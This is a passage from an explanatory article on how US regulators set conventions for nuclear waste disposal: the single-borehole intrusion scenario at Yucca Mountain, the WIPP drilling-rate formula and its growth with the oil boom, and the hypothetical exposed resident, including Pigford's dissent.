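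The rule states the exclusion openly, as a convention rather than a hidden guess. Still, someone who hears only that the repository "meets the human intrusion standard" could wrongly conclude that intruders would be safe.

### Why only one hole?

Some commenters on EPA's proposal wanted DOE to assume several intrusions rather than one, at other frequencies and for purposes other than finding water, including deliberate drilling into the repository. Others thought any intrusion was so improbable that the scenario was useless.

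EPA answered the second group directly, agreeing with the Academy that there was no scientifically defensible basis for ruling intrusion out, however few resources the site has. Its answer to the first group relied more on authority, saying that the comments gave insufficient reason to abandon the Academy's recommendations, which it described as very specific. But the Academy had offered the borehole only as an example. It had never found that one was the scientifically correct number, and its case against predicting intrusion does not favor one hole over five.

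EPA could have made a stronger case from the calculation. DOE averaged each projected dose over the possible locations of the hole, so the doses from several similar holes drilled at about the same time would roughly add up. On DOE's figures, it would take about 9,000 holes, each through a different package, to raise the median to 100 millirem a year, and that is most of the packages in the repository. For leaks down narrow boreholes, assuming ten holes instead of one would not change whether DOE passes.

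The number of holes matters more for the effects DOE does not calculate. Ten drilling crews could bring waste to the surface ten times, and a mine would not behave like a collection of water wells. The critics therefore have a better case against the kind of intrusion EPA chose than against the number of holes.

### The 2004 ruling and the limits of 2008

EPA's original limit for the borehole was 15 millirem a year, but it applied only to doses within 10,000 years of disposal. DOE had to project later doses and publish them in its environmental impact statement. EPA thought projections beyond 10,000 years were too uncertain for judging whether a repository complied.

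Combined with the timing clause, this cutoff meant that a package that resisted the drill for more than 10,000 years would push the intrusion past the end of the compliance period. EPA already knew from DOE's estimates that drillers would recognize a package for at least thousands of years. With DOE's later date of 200,000 years, no dose limit would have applied to the borehole, and DOE could have met the intrusion standard just by showing that its packages would last.

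On 9 July 2004 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia struck down the 10,000-year period. According to EPA's account, the court ruled that the period was not "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings, as Congress had required it to be. The Academy had advised EPA to drop it. The court also struck down the same period in NRC's rule, according to NRC's notice in the Federal Register (2009).

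In August 2005 EPA proposed to extend both the main dose standard and the intrusion standard to the time of the highest dose. The limit would stay at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years, then rise to 350, judged by the median of DOE's projections. NIRS, an American group that campaigns against nuclear power, called this a transparent attempt to keep the site "licensable". It pointed to an earlier DOE assessment of the repository as a whole, in which the highest mean dose was about 600 millirem a year and the median about 200. By those figures, the repository would have met a limit of 350 judged by the median but not one judged by the mean.

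EPA's final rule of October 2008 lowered the later limit to 100 millirem a year, below both figures NIRS had cited. The borehole limits are now 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal and 100 millirem a year from then until 1 million years. They match the limits for the repository without intrusion, as the Academy had recommended. By EPA's 2001 estimate of cancer risk, each year of exposure at 100 millirem carries about a 58 in a million chance of fatal cancer.

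DOE applied for its licence in June 2008, four months before the final rule, so its safety analysis compares the borehole dose with the proposed limit of 350 millirem. The difference between the proposed and final limits has no practical effect when the projected dose is 0.011 millirem. The important change was that the rule now set a numerical limit for a late intrusion. The description of the drilling stayed the same in substance. The seven clauses that DOE quoted in its application match NRC's current text, last amended in December 2016.

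### Where the rules and the licence stand in 2026

NRC amended its licensing rule in 2009 to cover the period up to 1 million years, but has never decided whether DOE meets the rule. A licence requires a hearing before panels of administrative judges. According to NRC, the judges had admitted about 300 objections to the application when the proceeding was suspended on 30 September 2011. In 2013 a court ordered NRC to resume its review with its remaining money. NRC's *High-Level Waste Disposal* records that its staff completed the safety evaluation in January 2015 and a supplement on environmental effects in May 2016, but the hearing remains suspended.

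As a result, no judge has heard the arguments for and against the 200,000-year date. Nevada, which opposes the project, has tried to end the case. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects criticized NRC for refusing to lift the suspension, because the suspension kept NRC from considering three motions that the state had planned against the application.

The federal government is now considering sites other than Yucca Mountain. In 2026 DOE signed preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho for nuclear campuses that could include disposal, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’*. A DOE spokesperson said Congress would probably have to change the clause that makes Yucca Mountain the only permitted site. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had told a House subcommittee in April that some work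 on the disposal law was likely, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOE’s Wright Says He’ll Work With Congress on Nuclear Waste Law* (2026).

Nevada's two senators have reintroduced a bill that would repeal the site's designation and revoke the licensing proceeding. Senator Jacky Rosen told KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, that they would press for it after the August recess and might attach it to a defence spending bill. Yucca Mountain is still the designated site, and both agencies' rules for it remain in place.

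Those rules apply only to Yucca Mountain. Unless Congress or EPA changes the law, a repository for spent fuel in Utah or Tennessee would come under EPA's general disposal standards, which require DOE to estimate how often people will drill. EPA has already decided how DOE should make that estimate at WIPP.

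## The drilling rate prescribed for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

EPA first gave figures for future drilling in 1985, in non-binding guidance on its general disposal standards. According to EPA's *Appendix C to Part 191*, an agency assessing a repository near sedimentary rock need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, or more than 3 for a repository in other formations. These were upper limits rather than estimates, because the assessing agency still had to consider each site's features and warnings.

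EPA also explained why it narrowed the question to drilling. It regarded intrusion as the most speculative way for a repository to fail, and pointed out that some conceivable intrusions would be so destructive that no reasonable site or design could help. It thought analysts should concentrate on realistic intrusions that siting, design or warnings could make less harmful, so exploratory drilling could be the most severe case they considered. This argument is about which intrusions are useful to test, and it doesn't justify choosing 30 boreholes rather than 10 or 100.

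In February 1996 EPA issued separate criteria for WIPP, which replaced the ceiling with a formula.

### A century of wells

EPA's *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006) reproduces section 194.33 of those criteria, which contains the formula. DOE must count the deep holes drilled in the Delaware Basin over the past 100 years, calculate a rate for each resource sought, and add the rates. It must then assume that drilling continues at random times and places throughout the 10,000 years. The result is a stipulated rate, meaning a frequency of future events that a rule sets and analysts use as a probability.

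The Delaware Basin, which contains WIPP, is an oil and gas region of about 23,100 square kilometres in west Texas and southeastern New Mexico. A hole counts as deep if it reaches the level of the repository. In DOE's first application, oil and gas accounted for 99 percent of these holes, and most of the rest were for potash (a salt used in fertilizer) or sulfur. DOE leaves out the holes it drilled to study WIPP. It also leaves shallow holes out of the assessment because EPA agreed they would have little effect on the repository.

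For the 1996 application, the calculation was:

10,804 holes ÷ 23,102 km² ÷ 100 years × 10,000 years ≈ 46.8 holes per km²

Since 10,000 years is 100 centuries, the formula amounts to repeating the last century's drilling a hundred times.

EPA fixed several assumptions besides the drilling rate. DOE must treat drilling for resources as the most severe form of intrusion, but it can ignore anyone who drills for the waste. It must assume that drillers will keep using the techniques, hole sizes and seals common in the basin at the time of its application. It does not have to analyse what they do to extract the resource after drilling.

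For mining, EPA chose a number outright. Under EPA's *Scope of performance assessments* (2006), DOE must assume a 1 in 100 chance in each century that miners remove all the minerals at the site that resemble those now mined in the basin. This can happen only once. Over 100 centuries, the chance that it happens is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

DOE may limit its analysis to mining's effect on how easily water moves through the surrounding rock. The mining probability is more of a convention than the drilling rate, because it isn't based on a count and will stay at 1 in 100 however much potash people mine.

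### From a rate to a chance of release

To turn the drilling rate into a probability, an analyst also needs the area of the buried waste. The expected number of holes that hit it, *m*, is:

*m* = rate × waste area × time

DOE models the holes as a Poisson process, in which they occur independently of one another at a constant average rate. The chance of exactly *k* hits is then:

P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

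Suppose that the waste covers 0.1 square kilometres, a round number that keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that guards prevent all drilling for 100 years, the longest that EPA lets anyone rely on them. That leaves 9,900 years, so at the 1996 rate *m* is 46.8 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 4.6. These are the results for that rate and three others:

| Rate per km² per 10,000 years | Expected hits | No hit | One hit | Two or more |
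|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (1985 ceiling, other formations) | 0.3 | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| 30 (1985 ceiling, sedimentary rock) | 3.0 | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| 46.8 (DOE's 1996 application) | 4.6 | 1% | 5% | 95% |
| 141.6 (DOE's count for 2023) | 14.0 | Less than 0.001% | About 0.001% | More than 99.99% |

At the lowest drilling rate, most futures contain no hits. Several hits are almost certain at either WIPP rate, so whether the site complies depends on how much waste they release.

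DOE originally assumed that markers and records would also reduce drilling. Its 1996 application cut the drilling rate to a hundredth of its normal value between 100 and 700 years after closure, according to DOE's *Consideration of Drilling Events in Performance Assessments* (2014). In the example, this lowers the expected number of hits only from 4.6 to 4.4, because 600 years is a small part of the total period.

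DOE then simulated 10,000 possible futures. For each one, it randomly drew when and where people drill, how radioactive the waste is at each hole, and how drillers plug the hole. It also drew whether the hole reaches a pocket of pressurized brine beneath the repository, and whether anyone mines the area. Brine can carry dissolved waste, and two holes can do more damage together than separately if one of them lets in pressurized brine.

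EPA lists four ways in which waste can escape through a hole:

- **Cuttings and cavings** are pieces of waste that the drill bit cuts out or that fall into the hole from its sides, and that come up during drilling.
- **Spallings** are solid waste that gas forces up the hole when the pressure in the repository exceeds 8 megapascals, about 80 times atmospheric pressure.
- **Direct brine releases** occur when contaminated brine flows up to the surface over hours or days.
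- **Releases to the Culebra** occur when brine rises into the Culebra, a layer of dolomite rock, and then moves sideways beyond the site.

Waste that reaches the surface counts toward the WIPP limit but not in the borehole test for Yucca Mountain. The WIPP limit applies to the total radioactive material that escapes over 10,000 years, rather than to anyone's dose, so DOE can test compliance without deciding who lives nearby.

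EPA measures the total release in "EPA units", which it scales to the amount of waste in the repository. The chance of releasing more than 1 unit in 10,000 years must be no more than 1 in 10, and the chance of releasing more than 10 units must be no more than 1 in 1,000. In the assessment for DOE's 2019 application, the average release was about 0.069 units at the 1 in 10 point and 0.75 units at the 1 in 1,000 point. Both are less than a tenth of their limits.

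### How the rate tripled

DOE recounts the wells every year, and its *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024) gives the totals since 1996. The table shows the latest count that DOE had completed before each application. Some assessments may be based on an older count, because DOE has to finalize its inputs before it runs the models.

| Count for | Deep holes in the past century | Rate per km² per 10,000 years | DOE's application | EPA's decision |
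|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 10,804 | 46.8 | October 1996 | Certified, May 1998 |
| 2003 | 12,316 | 53.3 | March 2004 | Recertified, April 2006 |
| 2008 | 13,824 | 59.8 | March 2009 | Recertified, November 2010 |
| 2013 | 16,633 | 72.0 | March 2014 | Recertified, July 2017 |
| 2018 | 22,886 | 99.1 | March 2019 | Recertified, May 2022 |
| 2023 | 33,737 | 141.6 | March 2024, for two new waste panels | Approved, July 2025 |

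The 1996 rate was more than 50% above the 1985 ceiling for sedimentary rock, and the 2023 rate is nearly five times that ceiling. The boom in oil and gas caused the increase. In the year to August 2023, companies completed 1,174 deep wells in the basin, all for oil and gas production. Roughly two-thirds of the deep holes in the century-long record date from after 1996.

The increase lasts because the rate is based on wells drilled over the past 100 years. Each year DOE adds new wells and drops those more than a century old. Very few are that old, so DOE expects the rate to rise for many more years. Even if all drilling stopped tomorrow, most wells from the boom would stay in the count until the end of this century.

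Incomplete paperwork also affects the drilling rate. DOE used to classify wells without a recorded depth as shallow, although most of them turned out to be deep. EPA objected in its 2022 decision that this delayed their entry into the drilling rate, and DOE has since revised the formula. If DOE had divided all 33,737 holes by the area, as it did in earlier years, the rate for 2023 would be 146.0. The published rate is 141.6, which is about what results from leaving out the 1,040 wells that still lacked complete paperwork, although DOE states that the rate includes them. The difference is only 3 percent, but the revision seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect.

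### What the higher rate does to the calculated releases

In March 2024 DOE asked EPA to approve two more waste panels, which are groups of underground disposal rooms. DOE had lost space in the south end of the repository after a radiation accident contaminated it in 2014. Like a higher drilling rate, a larger waste area makes it more likely that randomly placed holes will hit waste.

DOE based its analysis of the enlarged, 12-panel repository on its 2019 assessment and kept many of the older inputs. EPA (2025) had concerns about several of these and reran the model with its own values, including a drilling rate from DOE's 2024 monitoring. The higher rate directly increased the cuttings and cavings, as expected, since each borehole that hits waste brings some of it up. The higher rate and higher pressure in the repository together increased the spallings. EPA attributed the increase in direct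 brine releases to pressure and the amount of brine.

Total releases stayed below EPA's limits, even at the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range. EPA changed its assumptions about chemistry and borehole plugs at the same time, so the total does not show how much of the increase came from drilling alone. A tenfold margin also does not mean that WIPP could pass with ten times as many holes, because holes can interact through the brine.

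EPA (2025) approved the panels in a letter at the end of July. Many commenters had wanted a formal rulemaking first, noting that EPA had written in 2021 that new panels would "likely require a rulemaking". EPA (2025) responded that in 2021 it had not known that DOE already had survey data for the area. It added that the panels mainly replaced lost space and that the public had had more than nine months to comment.

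EPA set the drilling formula through public rulemaking in 1996, as the Academy had recommended for assumptions about people at Yucca Mountain. Recertification does not require a rulemaking, so each new value from the formula enters the assessment without one. EPA has allowed DOE to submit its next recertification application five years after the notice that the last one was complete, which is late November 2026.

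### Whose drilling practices count?

DOE and EPA also have to decide what counts as current practice, which can matter as much as the number of holes. For example, state and federal rules require operators to plug a well before they abandon it, and DOE assumes that no waste later escapes through a hole with one continuous plug.

Until 2014 DOE used wells across the New Mexico part of the basin to estimate how common continuous plugs were. For 2019 it counted only wells in the potash leasing area around WIPP, and the share with continuous plugs rose from 4 to 40 percent. DOE argued that drillers at WIPP would follow the leasing area's rules because WIPP lies within it.

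EPA disagreed because operators in the leasing area can get a waiver where there is no potash worth mining, and DOE had found in 1996 that this was true of the repository site. When EPA restored the original method, the average release at the 1 in 1,000 probability level rose from 0.75 to 0.90 units, still well under the limit of 10. In 2023 EPA accepted a compromise that used the nine townships around WIPP, where about 17 percent of plugged wells have a continuous plug.

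All of these percentages come from records of real wells. They differ because they rest on different judgments about which wells resemble a future hole through the repository. EPA argued its position as a forecast, writing that future boreholes "most likely would not be abandoned with a continuous plug". Nobody knows whether potash rules, waivers or plugging will exist in 5,000 years, so the statement makes sense only under the convention that present practice continues.

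In air drilling, drillers clear the hole with compressed air instead of mud. During the 1998 certification, commenters argued that this could bring up much more waste and put WIPP over the limits, and that DOE had left it out. DOE searched the records of 3,349 wells in the New Mexico part of the basin and found 7, about 0.2 percent, where drillers had used air in the salt at repository depth, though it had not verified all seven. It found no confirmed case in the nine townships, where regulations require drillers to use brine in the salt.

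EPA accepted that air drilling was not common practice. That is enough under a rule that projects current practice, but it would be a weak argument that air drilling is too unlikely to matter. With 4.6 expected hits and a 0.2 percent chance that each one uses air, the chance of at least one such hit in 10,000 years is about 1 percent. This is a hundred times the probability below which DOE may ignore an event, and ten times the 1 in 1,000 probability at which EPA tests large releases. EPA's better argument was that even with air drilling, the amount of spalled waste would fall within the range DOE had already calculated.

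The treatment of fluid injection is harder to defend. Oil companies pump water underground to push out more oil, and they also inject the salty water that comes up with the oil. DOE must consider injection on existing leases that operators are likely to develop soon. It need not analyse any technique for recovering resources from holes drilled later. DOE therefore projects today's drilling over 10,000 years but projects what drillers do with their wells only for the near future.

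Injection is not rare in the nine townships, which in 2023 had 62 active wells for disposing of salty water and 5 other injection wells. Elsewhere in New Mexico, regulators have restricted disposal to reduce earthquakes. Leaving out later injection simplifies the test, but a critic can fairly ask why the test should follow current practice for drilling but not for injection.

Current practice also changes. In 1996 DOE reported that horizontal drilling was uncommon in the basin because it cost too much. By 2023 about 95 percent of the rigs in the wider region were drilling horizontally. The wells completed near WIPP that year go down about 3 kilometres and then run sideways for at least 2.7 kilometres. A company could use such a well to reach oil beneath the repository without drilling through the waste, but DOE's formula still counts it as one more deep hole at a random location.

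### Is the rate a forecast?

The rate would be a poor forecast. It implies about 3.3 million deep wells in the Delaware Basin over the next 10,000 years, but two of Sandia's expert teams expected drilling for resources to end within about 500 years. The rate is also lower than the current drilling rate. If companies kept completing 1,174 wells a year, there would be 508 per square kilometre after 10,000 years, more than three times what DOE assumes.

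EPA does not claim in the rule that either figure is right. It requires that drilling "shall be assumed to occur" at random, and derives the frequency from a record anyone can check. Its formula followed the Academy's conclusion that science cannot predict intrusion, and the Academy's reasons apply in New Mexico as much as in Nevada. EPA can accept that conclusion and still prescribe a rate, as long as the rate is a convention.

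The convention has advantages over a panel of experts. A critic who thinks DOE has the wrong rate can count the wells, which is how EPA caught the paperwork problem. DOE also cannot choose a convenient rate. The rate has tripled since it first applied, which makes the test harder to pass.

But the drilling record cannot determine which time window or region to use. A ten-year window would give a much higher rate than a hundred-year window, and the record cannot show which rate is correct for the year 7000. Precise figures such as 141.6 make these choices easy to overlook.

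Supporters of the rule could reply that the choice hardly matters because the oil will run out, which makes the rate almost certainly too high in the long run. They may well be right, but they would have to defend that prediction against the possibility that people will drill the basin for something else. DOE already watches for geothermal projects there, though it has found none. If EPA's confidence in WIPP depended on the oil running out, the stipulated rate would include an unstated guess about future drilling.

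Readers are most likely to mistake the drilling convention for a prediction when DOE and EPA report the results. In its monitoring report, DOE says that the model "predicts the likelihood, frequency, and severity" of releases from future drilling. EPA states its limits as probabilities over 10,000 years and finds a "reasonable expectation" that WIPP will meet them. The calculated probabilities apply only if the last century of drilling repeats itself a hundred times, so they should not be read as the real chances of a release.

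## The reference biosphere and the hypothetical resident

DOE can show that WIPP meets EPA's limit on total releases without assuming who lives nearby, although a separate limit covers doses to individuals if nobody disturbs the repository. The main standard at Yucca Mountain limits a person's yearly dose, so DOE needs a description of the exposed person. EPA and NRC wrote most of that description.

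The final output of the geological models is the concentration of radioactivity in groundwater, in becquerels per litre (one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). For each route by which contamination reaches people, such as drinking water, crops or beef, the analyst calculates the concentration and multiplies it by the amount a person takes in over a year. The analyst then uses a dose coefficient to convert the becquerels swallowed or inhaled into sieverts, and adds up the doses from all the routes.

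With habits and crops fixed, the dose is proportional to the contaminant concentration. Geology and engineering determine how much contamination arrives. The dose also depends on how much water dilutes it, how much of that water people consume and how their bodies respond, and the values for these are mostly set by convention.

### What NRC holds fixed

The conventions are in sections 63.305 and 63.312 of NRC's *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain*. Section 63.305 requires DOE to base the reference biosphere on present knowledge of the region and to assume that society, human biology, knowledge and technology stay as they were when DOE applied for its licence in June 2008. DOE must vary the geology, hydrology and climate, using "cautious, but reasonable" assumptions about how they could change.

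Section 63.312 describes the RMEI, a hypothetical resident who:

- lives outside the controlled area around the repository, above the highest concentration in the plume (the body of contaminated groundwater);
- has the average diet and living style of today's residents of Amargosa Valley, a farming town south of the mountain, which DOE must establish by surveys;
- uses well water with the average concentration that results when wells draw 3,000 acre-feet a year, about 3.7 billion litres;
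- drinks 2 litres of well water a day;
- is an adult with a present-day metabolism.

EPA designed the resident as a composite, with average values for most characteristics and high values for one or two. The high values are the resident's location and the 2 litres of local water drunk each day, which is high because most people also drink liquids from elsewhere. Some commenters wanted the resident to be a child, a pregnant woman or an infirm person. EPA replied that its estimate of cancer risk already averages over both sexes and all ages after birth. It thought the risk before birth was similar but would add little to the lifetime risk, because pregnancy is short.

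### One release in different amounts of water

An example with technetium-99 shows how much depends on the volume of water. Suppose that 10¹⁰ becquerels reach the wells each year, and that swallowing one becquerel gives an adult 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ sieverts. In 3,000 acre-feet of water, the concentration is:

10¹⁰ Bq ÷ (3.7 × 10⁹ litres) ≈ 2.7 Bq per litre

At 2 litres a day, the resident drinks 730 litres a year:

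2.7 Bq per litre × 730 litres × 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ Sv per Bq ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ Sv

The resident's dose from drinking the water is 1.3 microsieverts (0.13 millirem), less than 1 percent of the 15 millirem allowed in the first 10,000 years. EPA expected most of the resident's dose to come from food irrigated with contaminated water, so the total would be more than twice the dose from drinking.

The next table keeps the release the same and changes only the volume of water. The volumes come from the range EPA considered in its rulemaking, 10 to 4,000 acre-feet.

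| Acre-feet a year | What the volume represents | Bq per litre | Dose from drinking (millirem a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Household use by 25 people | 811 | 38 |
| 120 | A community of about 150 people | 68 | 3.2 |
| 1,285 | An average alfalfa farm and 25 people | 6.3 | 0.29 |
| 3,000 | The volume in NRC's rule | 2.7 | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | The top of EPA's range | 2.0 | 0.09 |

With 10 acre-feet of water, this release would exceed the 15-millirem limit through drinking water alone, while with 120 acre-feet the dose would be well below it. A different release or dose coefficient would change every dose in the table by the same factor, so the smallest volume would always give 300 times the dose of the volume in the rule.

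The table assumes that the wells capture the whole release, which is unrealistic for the smallest volumes. DOE's modelling put the plume at about 2 kilometres wide where the resident lives, so most of the contamination would flow past a few household wells. The dose from those wells could not exceed the dose from drinking the plume undiluted. Choosing a small volume therefore raises the dose by less than 300-fold, and how much less depends on the plume.

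Averaging also weakens the requirement that the resident live above the highest concentration. The wells must draw water from the most contaminated part of the plume, but they mix it with cleaner water before anyone drinks it.

### Where the 3,000 acre-feet came from

EPA chose the volume for a separate standard that protects groundwater, and suggested that NRC might use it for the resident as well. It started with the water that people use, or soon might use, south of the mountain:

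- two average alfalfa farms, at 1,275 acre-feet each: 2,550
- a planned science museum and industrial park: 100
- a community of about 150 people: 120

These add up to 2,770 acre-feet. EPA included two farms because an average farm, if square, would be only about a kilometre across, half the width of the plume. Nobody grew or planned to grow alfalfa where DOE must calculate the dose. The real farms were 25 to 30 kilometres from the repository, and EPA transferred their water demand to a point about 18 kilometres away. It said explicitly that it was not assuming farms existed there.

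EPA then added an allowance for uncertainty to reach 3,000, an increase it described as about 10 percent but which was about 8. It added the extra water because it could not be certain that the wells of two farms would span the plume. If the wells already capture the whole release, however, the extra water only dilutes it and lowers the calculated dose by about 8 percent.

EPA also checked the 3,000 acre-feet figure another way. The basin containing Yucca Mountain supplies about a fifth of the groundwater flowing into the farming area, and a fifth of the water used there in the late 1990s came to between 2,800 and 3,700 acre-feet. EPA called 3,000 conservative here because it was near the low end, although in the other calculation it had treated more water as the cautious choice. The inconsistency hardly matters compared with the 400-fold range of volumes that EPA had considered.

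At EPA's figure of 0.4 acre-feet per person, 3,000 acre-feet would meet the household needs of 7,500 people. About ten people then lived at Lathrop Wells, the road junction closest to the chosen location. EPA did not use their demand alone because it had concluded from its own evaluations, and public commenters agreed, that nobody could credibly model such a small volume. This reason concerns the limits of groundwater models rather than how future people will live.

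### Keeping society as it is while the climate changes

EPA had already assumed at WIPP that society would stay as it is today, which it calls the "future states" assumption. For Yucca Mountain, it reasoned that people can imagine an unlimited number of future societies, and that weighing them all would make a decision extraordinarily difficult without making anyone demonstrably safer. One commenter called it arrogant and insensitive to assume that all future people will be like us. EPA agreed that many futures are possible, but followed the Academy's advice to assume current technology and living patterns.

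Appendix D of the Academy report describes the same choice more bluntly. It treats future diets as unknowable, so assuming that future people eat as we do amounts to an "unavoidable policy decision" to protect people with diets like ours, or with diets that would expose them no more. On this view, making the assumption doesn't require believing that diets will stay the same.

The convention also holds medicine at its present level. DOE cannot assume that doctors will learn to cure most cancers, which would reduce the harm from a given dose, and it does not have to consider a society that has lost today's treatments.

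Assumptions about climate are harder to separate from assumptions about people. In 2001 EPA expected the area to stay much as it is for 10,000 years, because the Sierra Nevada keeps rain away. This forecast made a present-day resident a reasonable choice for that period. EPA warned that over longer periods the global climate would almost certainly pass through several glacial cycles and spend most of the time in the glacial state. The difficulty of choosing an appropriate resident for such times was one reason it gave for stopping at 10,000 years.

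Following the 2004 court ruling, the test now runs to 1 million years, with a resident who still lives like the people of Amargosa Valley. For the period after 10,000 years, NRC has DOE represent a changed climate by the amount of water that seeps deep into the mountain, averaging 41 millimetres a year within a range of 10 to 100. But the routes by which contamination reaches people must remain "consistent with arid or semi-arid conditions", so more water can reach the waste while the resident still lives in a dry climate.

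This combination probably makes the calculated dose higher. In a wetter valley, people would need less irrigation from wells, and streams could dilute contaminants that reached the surface. It would still be strange to read the combination as a description of any particular future.

In 1992, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board advised analysts to replace site-specific calculations about human behaviour with simple reference models and a hypothetical "reference community" for periods beyond about 10,000 years. NRC's rule, by contrast, applies surveys of one Nevada town to the year 500,000. A generic community would make it more obvious that the calculation is not a prediction, but would lose the connection to the site's actual soil and water.

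### Two ways to choose the exposed person

The Academy's committee gave EPA two illustrations of how to define the critical group, both in the appendices to its report. They differ mainly in whether the analyst estimates the chance that people will use contaminated water or assumes that someone does.

Appendix C describes a "probabilistic critical group". It uses a Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs:

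1. Choose the kind of people likely to receive the highest doses. The committee's example is a farming community like the present one in Amargosa Valley.
2. Survey their diets, farms and wells. Use soil, slope and depth to groundwater to map where such farms could exist, including land that is empty only because the government restricts access.
3. Simulate many possible plumes and find where each one passes under land that people could farm.
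4. For each plume, find the time at which the people above it would be at greatest risk.
5. Place simulated farms, wells and households around the map at random, many times over, in line with the surveys.
6. Calculate the dose to each simulated inhabitant.
7. Divide the map into subareas and find the average risk in each. The subarea with the highest average, together with any that have at least a tenth of it, contains the critical group for that plume.
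8. Average the critical group's risk over all the plumes.

The committee worried that under some versions of this method, the calculated risk would fall whenever DOE knew less about where the plume would go, giving DOE a good reason not to study the site.

Appendix D describes a critical group that includes a subsistence farmer:

1. Calculate the possible concentrations throughout the plume as it changes over time.
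2. Put the farmer's well where and when the concentration is highest, unless a natural feature rules out drilling there.
3. Assume that the farmer drinks only this water and eats only food grown with it, allowing for any dilution that pumping causes.
4. Convert a lifetime's intake into a dose and then a risk, and average over the possible concentrations.
5. Take about half of the result as the risk to an average member of the group.

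The last step relies on the criterion that doses within a critical group should vary no more than tenfold. If the group's risks are spread evenly between 10 and 100 percent of the farmer's risk, the average is 55 percent.

Like the borehole test at Yucca Mountain, this method takes the unlucky event for granted.

### Pigford's dissent

Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley, argued in his dissent (Appendix E) that a regulator should protect the person with the highest calculated exposure, because that would also protect everyone with a similar diet and sensitivity to radiation. That person is the subsistence farmer. The method was also common practice. Pigford cited repository projects in Britain, Sweden, Finland, Canada and Switzerland, as well as NRC calculations that assumed a farm family of three with a contaminated well.

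Pigford thought Appendix C left too much to the analyst. The committee allowed rule makers to base the group on almost any population, and supporters of the method had suggested using Las Vegas. The analyst could also manipulate the subareas. Suppose ten people in a subarea each receive 100 millirem a year. If the analyst moves the boundary outward to include 90 people who receive nothing, the average falls to 10 millirem and, as Pigford wrote, the repository "would appear to be safer."

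The committee had partly anticipated this problem. It wanted subareas small enough to show how doses vary from place to place, and it hoped EPA's rulemaking would produce guidelines against manipulation. An analyst would still have to decide what counts as small enough.

Pigford also argued that if the subsistence-farmer calculation proved too strict, it would be far better to raise the permitted dose than to weaken the scenario. Anyone can see and dispute a higher limit, but a more lenient assumption about farms and wells can have the same effect without most people noticing. This point applies to any regulator who sets assumptions by rule.

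The dissent contains no dose figures, but Pigford gave some in an interview for *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations on Yucca Mountain Health* (1995). He said early calculations by Yucca Mountain contractors had shown a subsistence farmer receiving about 1 rem (1,000 millirem) a year, when 10 to 30 millirem would normally be acceptable. He put the resulting lifetime chance of developing cancer at one in 30. For 70 years at 1 rem a year, the committee's factor of 5 fatal cancers per 100 sieverts gives a similar risk of 3.5 percent, or about one in 29.

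The calculations behind the 1 rem were preliminary, and Pigford acknowledged in his dissent that they rested on very conservative assumptions about the site and the engineering. They are weak evidence about the design that DOE later submitted. He also claimed that the committee's approach would allow about 3,000 times as much radioactive material to escape as his own. The article does not derive that number, and Appendix C does not specify enough values for anyone to check it.

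Pigford suspected that the high doses had influenced the committee. By his account, once the members had seen the doses, they began discussing how the standard would affect the project. The committee then heard from a contractor for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, who assumed that most residents would live near the site part-time and would rarely drill into contaminated water. Pigford's later paper, *The Yucca Mountain Standard* (1996), extended the charge of unprecedented leniency to proposals by Congress, DOE and the nuclear industry.

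Robert Fri, the committee's chair, replied in Appendix F that Pigford was making a policy argument rather than a scientific one. Most members thought Appendix C was more clearly consistent with the definition of a critical group, though they accepted that other approaches might qualify. Some feared that the subsistence farmer could become an extreme case based on unreasonable assumptions. Fri wanted the public to debate at what point cautious assumptions become extreme.

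Fri was right that this is a policy choice, as the committee had already concluded about exposure scenarios in general, but the majority's preference is a policy choice too. In the 1995 article he reduced the dispute to whether to assume that someone will drill where the contamination is worst, and said that the majority's answer was no. He added that over such long periods people can come up with "scenarios that either pass or fail the project". That is a good reason to settle the scenario before anyone knows the calculated dose, but it was too late to do so at Yucca Mountain.

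### EPA's composite resident

EPA adopted neither of the committee's illustrations. It rejected the subsistence farmer because no one had shown that people lived that way at Yucca Mountain or in the path of the groundwater. The 1995 article about Pigford, however, had stated that subsistence farmers lived in Amargosa Valley. The two claims may use different definitions, since growing much of one's own food is a looser standard than relying on it entirely.

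EPA gave six reasons for choosing the RMEI over a critical group. Among them were that regulators often estimate doses to individuals whose habits they cannot know, and that EPA had used the RMEI approach before but had never used a critical group. EPA also believed that the RMEI would protect the general population, that it would do so about as well as a small critical group, and that regulators could make the test stricter through the values they chose, within limits set by local data.

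The remaining reason was simplicity. EPA feared that a critical group spread over a wide area would include people who received little or no dose, and so lower the average. It described the group as fixed in place regardless of where the plume went, which is not quite right, because in step 7 of Appendix C the analyst identifies a new high-risk area for each simulated plume. EPA's worry is justified only if the analyst draws the subareas too large, which was Pigford's complaint.

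EPA took Pigford's side on the question that Fri had singled out and placed the resident above the most contaminated part of the plume. One commenter objected that a well would probably miss it. EPA replied that it would not be prudent to allow for the chance of a miss, because the purpose was to test the repository reasonably, not to predict exactly who would be exposed. The Academy nevertheless told EPA that its approach was "broadly consistent" with the committee's recommendation.

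EPA sided with the committee's majority on habits. The resident may keep a garden but does not farm for a living, and buys some food from outside the area. Suppose that in the technetium example, an entirely local diet would add 5 microsieverts a year to the 1.3 from drinking. A subsistence farmer would then receive 6.3 microsieverts, and a resident who got a tenth of their food locally would receive 1.8. EPA expected food to contribute most of the dose, but it set only the drinking rate high and left the diet at its average, so the resident is less "maximally exposed" than the name suggests.

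Some commenters who favoured the subsistence farmer called the RMEI "purely speculative". EPA agreed that its approach was speculative, as any projection must be, but said the subsistence farmer approach was more so because the agency knew of no such farmers in Amargosa Valley.
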